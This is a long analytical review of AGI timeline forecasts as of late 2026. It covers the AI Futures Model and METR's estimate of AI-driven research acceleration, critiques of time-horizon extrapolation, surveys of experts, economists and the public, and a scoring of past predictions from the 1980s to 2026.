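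| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 | AI has already raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the old rate |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The two dates for uplift per ECI point depend on whether AI was already helping noticeably a year earlier.

The linear extrapolation of research taste is the forecasters' best answer to people who doubt METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration. It depends only on the faster pace, which Anthropic's public scores support, and not on any further speed-up from automation. A sceptic can still object that the scores come mostly from well-specified tasks, so the forecasters have to judge how much taste a score represents and how much a SAR would need.

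The filtered model is the least convincing. It uses only the simulations in which AI's contribution had reached 1.7 by November 2026. The most aggressive of the August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a contribution that large, so the filter selects a small and unusual group of runs. It also treats METR's uncertain estimate as a fact. The model's median of February 2027 is also hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet make major advances in model training on its own. Adding the requirement that the contribution was 1.2 in May moved the forecast later, because growth since May looked less steep than in a typical run that passed the original filter.

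The model gave a contribution of 1.7 less than a 4% chance, so the model could be wrong or METR's new estimate could be too high. Someone who fully trusted the model would start with odds of at least 24 to 1 against a contribution that large. To bring those odds to even, METR's report would have to be at least 24 times as likely if the contribution were that large as if it were smaller. METR's own uncertainty suggests the report is weaker evidence than that.

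The researchers never trusted the model that much, so they could reasonably update further. They looked into why it had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Until they can explain the error, the model is a doubtful guide to what happens next.

### Thresholds and faster-than-exponential growth

Forecasts based on time horizons depend on how long a horizon is considered enough and whether each doubling takes as long as the last. Suppose the 80% time horizon starts at 1.2 hours, the figure for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and first doubles in four months. The table shows how many months it would take to reach one or three years of work, counting 2,000 working hours to a year.

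| Each doubling takes | Months to one year of work | Months to three years of work |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 43 | 49 |
| 5% less time than the last | 34 | 37 |
| 10% less time than the last | 27 | 29 |

Tripling the threshold delays the forecast by at most six months, while assuming that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last brings it forward by well over a year. Under that assumption, if the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many take only 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The horizon becomes infinite by then whether it starts at an hour or a second, so today's measurement has little influence on the result. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal, argues that the data gave little support to the use of such curves in the model behind *AI 2027*.

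The AI Futures Project replies that growth in time horizons must eventually become faster than exponential, because some future AI will outperform people at tasks of every length and so have an infinite time horizon. METR (2026) considers this a good argument but warns that the model is highly sensitive to the exact shape of the curve, on which there is little data. The argument also doesn't establish when the curve will start to bend upwards, which could be next year or in twenty years. In August, the group preferred coding uplift partly because the shape of the curve matters less there.

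METR also says it isn't clear what a three-year horizon would mean, because most work that takes people months involves collaboration and METR's tasks don't. An AI with such a horizon might be able to do a three-year project alone, or it might need regular feedback from a manager.

A forecaster can also be wrong by years if they measure the horizon on one kind of task but set the threshold with another in mind. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks. That is 4.3 doublings, or 17 months at one doubling every four months. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons seem to be two or three times shorter than on METR's.

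Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues more broadly that the benchmark's design doesn't justify the conclusions people draw from it. But critics of extrapolation have made mistakes too. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked using straight lines on graphs to justify short timelines, and in 2026 its author added a note saying "It looks like I was wrong!" Continued growth on software tasks is good evidence that the trend was real, but not that reaching a particular point on it will produce an AC.

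In December 2025 the AI Futures Project calculated that if the leading AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group noted that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off, but it still gives the extrapolation some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work.

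### Reliance on data from Anthropic

Most of the November calculations use Anthropic's scores, its staff's estimates or its record of automated tasks, so they are not independent. An error in that data could move most of the dates at once. Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from checking much of the evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, proposes that Anthropic may have greatly increased its computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but not faster growth in experiment compute. By Tadepalli's calculation, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. If the total speed-up is 1.9, other causes would account for a factor of about 1.5. The explanation is plausible because a company whose researchers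 become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, but Tadepalli has no data showing that Anthropic did so.

He also thinks the staff's reported uplift is implausible. He calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. The percentage is so high because fifty people working in parallel achieve far less than fifty times as much as one. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount, or 30% of their team's computing power, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

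The trade-off question is better than asking people for a multiple, because it makes them think about what they would lose. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the answers measure only the gain since that model, not the total gain from AI. They also concern a different company. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is probably higher than 1.3, though not by much.

He also questions the step from SAR to TED-AI. An AI that is superb at AI research might still lack the data to become good at law, management or biology, where results come more slowly and are harder to check. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives no reason to think this step is easy. This objection applies much more strongly to the 35–65% forecast for TED-AI than to the forecast of a SAR in 2027.

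In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the report as strong evidence for shorter timelines but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now finds the first step much stronger. On the second, a doubling of the pace without a shortage of chips for experiments contradicts the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later. He adds that anyone who doubts that AI supplied the extra labour should conclude that research effort produces more progress than expected. This inference holds only if the acceleration is real and a large increase in experiment compute did not cause it.

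Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November update but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 slightly below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He notes that when growth is exponential, small changes in its acceleration can shift the date dramatically. His estimate seems a fairer reading of the evidence than either the February 2027 median or a confident rejection of 2027.

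A more basic weakness of the whole field, according to Sarma and colleagues, is that no AGI forecasts have yet resolved, so nobody can check whether events forecast at 50% happen about half the time. They also find little independent validation of the influential models.

### Simpler models and forecasting platforms

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a smaller model based on the AI Futures Model, with deliberately cautious assumptions. It leaves out research taste and assumes AI never automates all of the work. Its median date for AI to automate more than 99% of AI research was late 2032. The forecast predates METR's assessment of Anthropic, but it shows that very high automation could arrive within a decade even without the strongest feedback in the AI Futures Model.

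Forecasting platforms combine many people's predictions and settle each question by published rules. On Metaculus, where members compete for accuracy, the harder AGI question requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, and do well on exam and programming questions. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for this question and an easier one fell from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. The AI Futures Project cited a December 2025 estimate, combining Metaculus and another platform, Manifold, that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

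These rules make the question easier to settle but don't match the other milestones. A SAR without a robot body would fail the model-car test, and a system that passed every test might still be a poor researcher.

Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, a group of forecasters that monitors global risks, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. "Superhuman AI" could mean either a SAR or a TED-AI, and these have considerably different probabilities of arriving by the end of 2027 in the AI Futures Project's November forecast. Sentinel's revision is therefore better evidence of how far forecasters moved their dates in November than of agreement on a particular milestone.

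## Why forecasts of AGI differ by decades

Published forecasts for AGI, or for a milestone treated as equivalent, range from 2027 to the middle of the next century. The latest date comes from Hanson's *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated piece that mentions GPT-3 as current news. The Metaculus forecast comes from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

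| Forecaster | Milestone | Conditions | Median | Made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Sentinel | "Superhuman AI" | – | About 2028 | November 2026 |
| Adam Khoja | A model scores above 95% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale | – | End of 2028 | 2025 |
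| Thomas Kwa | AI automates over 99% of AI research | Deliberately cautious model | Late 2032 | February 2026 |
| Metaculus | One system passes four tests, including assembling a model car | – | 2033 | February 2026 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute panel | AGI (all desk work) | It happens before 2100 | 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| Experts, same panel | AGI (all desk work) | It happens before 2100 | 2050 | April–May 2026 |
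| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | HLMI (every task) | No major disruption to science | 2047 | Autumn 2023 |
| AI researchers, same survey | FAOL (every occupation) | – | 2116 | Autumn 2023 |
| Hanson | Human-level AI | – | About 2150 | Around 2022 |

### How much comes from definitions, conditions and dates

The same people give very different dates for different milestones. The panel's experts expect AI to reliably handle eight-hour software tasks twenty years before AGI, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 put 69 years between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore publish dates decades apart because they are forecasting different milestones.

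Forecasts also differ in the conditions they assume. A forecaster might give a SAR a 60% chance by the end of 2027 if nobody slows development, but see a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond then. Her overall chance is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%, so her unconditional median falls after 2027. A slowdown is a realistic possibility, since Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause. Dropping the panel's condition likewise moves the experts' median from 2050 to about 2057.

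Some forecasts were also soon out of date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel's experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The panel also answered before the autumn's major mathematical proofs and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

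Newer evidence alone probably wouldn't bring the panel's forecasts close to 2028, though. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, 74% of the panellists who answered both times changed their rating of AI's impact by 2040 by at most one level on the ten-level scale, and 11% lowered it by more than one level. In the year to February 2026, Metaculus's median forecast even moved two years later.

Forecasters still disagree widely when their milestones are matched. A TED-AI must beat top experts, so it is harder to reach than the panel's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues expect it about twenty years earlier than the panel expects AGI. The panel also requires a product on sale and the agreement of most panellists, but those requirements would plausibly add only a few years.

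### Recent trends or long-run base rates

In 1983 Hanson, then a 25-year-old physics student, read about impressive AI demonstrations, concluded that machines would soon outthink people, and left for Silicon Valley. He now argues that such demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, and that people misjudge how far AI still has to go because their own minds feel simpler than they are. He is very uncertain about 2150, but "pretty sure" that human-level AI won't arrive within thirty years, and he offers to bet on it.

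The record of false alarms alone doesn't justify a date that late. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. It starts by treating every possible chance per period as equally likely. After *n* periods without the event, the chance that it happens in the next period is

1/(*n* + 2),

and the chance that it happens within the next *n* + 1 periods is one half. Seven decades without AGI, from the 1950s to the 2010s, give an 11% chance for the 2020s and a median of about 2100. The formula ignores everything anyone knows about AI except that it hasn't reached human level, so recent progress is a reason to go earlier than 2100.

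Hanson also notes that the economy pays far more for human workers than for machines, more for machines than for computers, and more for computers than for AI, whose share he describes as very low and rising very slowly. The share is still low. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue, about $105 billion, is roughly 0.1% of world output. But if that revenue grew 4.1-fold a year, the rate the AI Futures Project extrapolated, it would equal 28% of today's world output in four years. Growth may well stall long before then, but a small share growing that fast is poor evidence that AGI is more than a century away.

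People who trust recent trends can also point out that the systems demonstrated in 1983 each did one thing, unlike today's models. Hanson could answer that enthusiasts in every decade had some reason to think theirs was different. That is a fair warning against extrapolating from tidy benchmarks to all work, but it isn't enough to support his median forecast of 2150, which he made before most of the relevant progress.

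### Whether faster coding leads to faster discovery

The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 assume that AI that is very good at coding will soon be very good at research, and that automated AI researchers will then quickly produce AI that is good at everything else. AI research suits this argument unusually well because it happens on computers and researchers can often find out within days whether an idea worked. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cites theoretical models in which growth keeps accelerating if AI automates both production and research.

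Sceptics reply that progress can be no faster than its slowest steps allow. A clinical trial that follows patients for two years takes at least two years, however quickly someone analyses the results. Even in AI research, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant overall acceleration.

METR's assessment supports the optimists, but only on AI research at one company. A forecaster could therefore reasonably expect a SAR by 2028 and AGI ten or more years later. The panel forecast a long gap between software skill and AGI, which suggests that many experts hold a similar view.

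### Whether AI spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for gradual change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building products with them, adopting those products, and reorganising work around them. The later stages depend on how fast people and institutions change, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic transformation to take decades. Their main precedent is electricity, which they also consider "normal" despite its importance. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work.

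*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is mainly a forecast about AI's effects, though people often treat it as a late forecast for AGI. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several *AI 2027* contributors. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be normal. They still disagree about how likely such a near-term deployment is.

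Surveys of businesses give stronger evidence that AI's effects are slow than that its adoption is slow. *Firm Data on AI* found that 69% of firms use AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The executives used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares US firms' predictions of their own AI use with their actual use between 2023 and 2026. At first, adoption was slower than the firms expected, then it was faster, and lately it has been about as expected.

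These figures describe ordinary firms. AI companies can use a new model the day it is ready, so AI research could speed up while hospitals are still negotiating contracts for older models. An AI that could do all desk work could also do much of the work needed for a company to adopt it, such as learning the software and rewriting procedures, but it couldn't as easily change liability law or win customers' trust. Slow adoption will therefore probably delay AGI's full economic effect, but it is only weak evidence that AGI itself will come late.

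### Forecasts of strong AI and modest growth

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or AI policy ("AI experts"), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Their slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 resemble those in the Forecasting Research Institute's first panel survey. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

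On average, the economists gave a 61% chance that experts would judge moderate or rapid progress to be the closest match, including a 14% chance for rapid progress. The table gives each group's median forecast for annual US economic growth, averaged over the five years before each date.

| Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2050, if progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
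| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups expected considerable progress in AI by 2030 but almost no change in growth from its recent average of 2.4%. The economists' most common explanation was slow and uneven adoption. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

Slow adoption explains the 2030 column well but is less convincing for 2050, because the rapid scenario leaves firms about twenty years to adopt machines that can already do most work as cheaply and reliably as people. The economists may expect other obstacles to last, or they may not have fully imagined the scenario. Their uncertainty was wide, with median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts of 1% and 7% for 2050 in the rapid scenario.

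Hanson expects human-level AI much later than these economists do, but he expects faster growth once it arrives. He thinks the economy would double every few months, compared with every 20 years at 3.5% annual growth, because factories could make everything needed to run more factories, including the workers. A modest growth forecast therefore isn't evidence that AGI is far away. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

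*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) finds estimates of AI's contribution to annual economic growth over the next decade ranging from 0.1% to 30%. It contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who projects a productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach growth of 18% a year. The two economists disagree less than a direct comparison of these figures would imply, because Acemoglu's is a projection and Korinek's is what would happen under strong assumptions about AI.

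AI's effect on economic output has been small so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". His estimate mostly measures spending on AI, not the benefits of using it. Small benefits today are consistent with both Narayanan and Kapoor's view and a forecast in which AI becomes able to replace whole jobs only in 2028.

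### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of Anthropic's staff with those of US adults. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

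PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. The August surveys covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults from an online panel. Only the adults could answer "don't know", and the analysis excluded those answers. Between 12% and 21% of the adults chose it, depending on the question, so the 39% corresponds to roughly 31–34% of all the adults asked. In a second survey in late September, after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the figure rose from 39% to 44%.

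Anthropic also put each person's answers into an economic model from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier. The median adult's answers implied US growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. In the Chicago study, members of the public who forecast growth directly said 2.4%, or 3.5% if AI progress was rapid. Either people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or the model predicts too much growth from those beliefs, or both. The gap is a reason not to quote 5.4% as the growth Americans expect.

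### Selection and incentives

Many of Anthropic's staff presumably chose to work at an AI company because they expected AI to matter a great deal, and they may profit if investors agree. They also use the newest models every day. 80,000 Hours says the leaders of AI companies likewise have an incentive to exaggerate, but have also been among the most accurate about recent progress. It adds that Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI. 80,000 Hours has its own stake in these forecasts, since it encourages people to work on the risks of AI.

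Sceptics have incentives too. Narayanan and Kapoor have written a book and a newsletter critical of AI hype, and an economist who predicted 20% growth would risk more professional embarrassment than one who predicted 2.5%. Lifland and colleagues want governments and companies to act quickly, so an early date is useful to them. However, they moved their forecasts later when their model changed in 2025.

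Even a carefully designed survey can have a low response rate and weak incentives for accuracy. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. They paid the experts $100 an hour and offered prizes for the best written explanations, not for the most accurate forecasts. Hanson's offer to bet is a better incentive in principle, but few people want to wait thirty years for a payout.

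Differences between professions explain only part of the disagreement. In the Chicago study, forecasts varied much more within each group than between groups. A quarter of the AI experts gave the slow scenario a chance of about 17% or less, while another quarter gave it 60% or more. Someone's job is therefore a poor guide to their forecast, at least outside the leading AI companies.

Agreement among experts would not remove most of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Suppose one expert's forecast centres on 2035 and another's on 2055, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The variance within each forecast is 10² = 100, and the variance between their centres is also 100, so the combined standard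 deviation is √200, or about 14 years. If the two experts agreed on a central date but remained as unsure, it would fall only to 10 years.

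## How earlier forecasts have fared

Most forecasts of AGI can't be checked yet, but people have predicted dates for it since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. The dates for many shorter-term forecasts of test scores, revenue and spending have also passed since 2022.

### Forecasts from the 1980s and 1990s

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's Fifth Generation planners | 1982 | Machines that converse, translate and interpret pictures within ten years | About thirty years late |
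| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010 | Missed |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1990 | A computer beats the world chess champion before the century ends | Correct (1997) |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Machines more intelligent than people, probably between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer passes for human in conversation (the Turing test) by 2029 | Open |

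The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, quotes Moravec as "confident" that exponential growth in computing would produce humanlike machines. He was right about the hardware. He thought that matching the brain would take about ten trillion operations a second, and supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, but nobody knew how to program them to think. Kurzweil, an inventor, also reasoned from the growth of computing power. His chess forecast came true, but he made many others, and Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed predictions by Kurzweil and other futurists in 2022, found them generally wrong, as Luu recalls in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*

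### Whether AGI is always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. They reduced each to a single date and found that 34 of the 95 dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. They found little support for a popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of the 55 people whose lifespan they could estimate put AI within five years of their own expected death.

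The paper is best known for its finding that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions (34% and 39% fell in the 16–25-year range). That finding is a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explained in 2016 that the analysis had misread a column of the spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert, so Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by profession:

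| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, although some are very small. Forecasts cluster most strongly around twenty years among people who specialise in AGI or in predicting the future. These people may have chosen that work because they expected AGI fairly soon.

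People who publish predictions also differ from people who answer a poll. The median answer in Michie's 1972 poll was 50 years, so the typical computer scientist then was much more cautious than the optimists people now quote. The database counted that whole poll as one prediction. The habit of predicting AGI in about twenty years is therefore a good reason to distrust a published date without an argument, but it isn't evidence that AGI is far away.

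Armstrong and Sotala also argued that people can predict the results of steady work much better than they can predict insights. For example, they thought nobody could say when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, though its age hinted that a proof was not imminent. Fourteen years later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge released the Lean proof he had found with Claude.

### The 2022 tournament

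In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. It closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled by 2025. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

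| Test | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because the same advance in language models raised every score. If they had been, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that all four would happen. If one cause settled all four questions, the joint probability could be as high as the smallest of the four, 2.3%. That is still a bad miss, but it is closer to a single forecasting error than to four separate ones.

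Across all the settled questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts, and both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The typical individual in either group did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, though the formula had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

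The tournament also asked about the inputs to AI. Superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. They expected the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms to improve only 1.2- to 1.6-fold a year. Rose Hadshar, working with the institute, put the superforecasters' growth rates and spending estimate into an Epoch AI model of when AI would make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. This moved the model's median date from 2036 to 2065.

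Superforecasters expected advanced AI late only partly because they underestimated its inputs. With their own input forecasts, the model produced a 53% chance of such growth by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly, they gave 3.75%. Most of them evidently doubted that more computing power and better algorithms would transform the economy that quickly, if at all, and correcting their input forecasts would not remove that doubt.

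### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Enthusiasts did much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half of the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
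| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters expected far more of AI than most people do, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half. An outdated starting figure explains some of the error, but the companies' revenue also grew about 4.8-fold in the year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

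Most forecasts for 2026 underestimated progress, especially in mathematics. In December 2024, the AI researchers' median forecast for AI solving a major open problem was about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months later. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, gave such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He also expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 32% by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. A median of 2054 allows some chance of a much earlier result, but it's hard to reconcile with one in 2026.

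The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a similar mistake. Its median expert forecast that the longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, and Claude Mythos Preview almost reached that before the survey closed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the forecast implied a doubling about every 216 days. That is slower than METR's long-run trend for 50% horizons, which is a doubling every 196 days. The rate since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, would have led to about 5.8 hours.

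Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours in February, she wrote on her blog, *Planned Obsolescence* (2026), that she now expected more than 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon in the autumn was about 40 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but her first forecast was clearly too low and her second now looks too high. Opinion about AGI has swung just as quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) notes that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

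Todd's own scoring, published in October 2026, covers the previous 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months. He says he erred partly because he averaged the slow trend from before 2024 with the faster one that followed, and the faster one continued.

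### How *AI 2027* compares with events

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to score because its scenario includes numbers and dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculates a pace for each measure. If something took 12 months in the scenario and 16 in reality, the pace is 12/16, or 75%.

In February they estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but its valuation was behind. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were furthest off, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. The overall figure depends heavily on the method. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

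By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised their estimate of the pace of progress to 70–90% of the scenario's. Some of that rise may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the disappointing one for SWE-bench, from what they counted. But new data also raised the estimate. Todd notes that the scenario gave the leading company $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, and Anthropic had about $65 billion.

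The scenario did worse on politics. China's government had not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and a survey measure of public concern about AI had hardly moved, which Lifland and colleagues call their biggest error. They are also grading their own work, though they published the February data for others to check. Even so, 70–90% is impressive for a scenario that many readers considered absurdly fast. But that figure mostly covers the scenario's early part. Its most important claims, that AI will take over AI research and then become superintelligent, concern 2027.

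### Forecasts that came too soon

Company leaders have missed several of their predicted dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted four as wrong. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September 2026, AI was writing more than 90% of code changes at Google DeepMind. That fits Todd's rule of thumb only if Amodei's prediction was about AI companies rather than all programmers.

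Vague claims are hard to score. The Ledger counts Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss, while Lifland and Kokotajlo rated *AI 2027*'s similar prediction, that AI agents would work more like employees that year, as fairly accurate. Amodei's best-known forecast is still open. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, he said in 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". He will probably be wrong if "almost all things" includes jobs such as plumbing and nursing.

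Predictions about jobs have done badly too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within about five years AI would read scans better than they could. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job*, reports that Hinton now admits the mistake. AI made radiologists more productive without replacing them. An earlier analysis by Open Philanthropy, a foundation, similarly found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

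Economic forecasts have a mixed record. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Sceptics have also been wrong. Ed Zitron, a commentator whose record Luu examined, called Meta "kind of a dying company" in 2024, and its revenue grew 22% the next year.

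### From test scores to AGI dates

People who forecast test scores accurately may still be wrong about when AGI will arrive. In the survey of 421 forecasters, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and those who expected it later predicted test scores about equally well. Someone can predict benchmark scores correctly and still not expect AGI until 2060 because they think benchmarks measure the wrong things.

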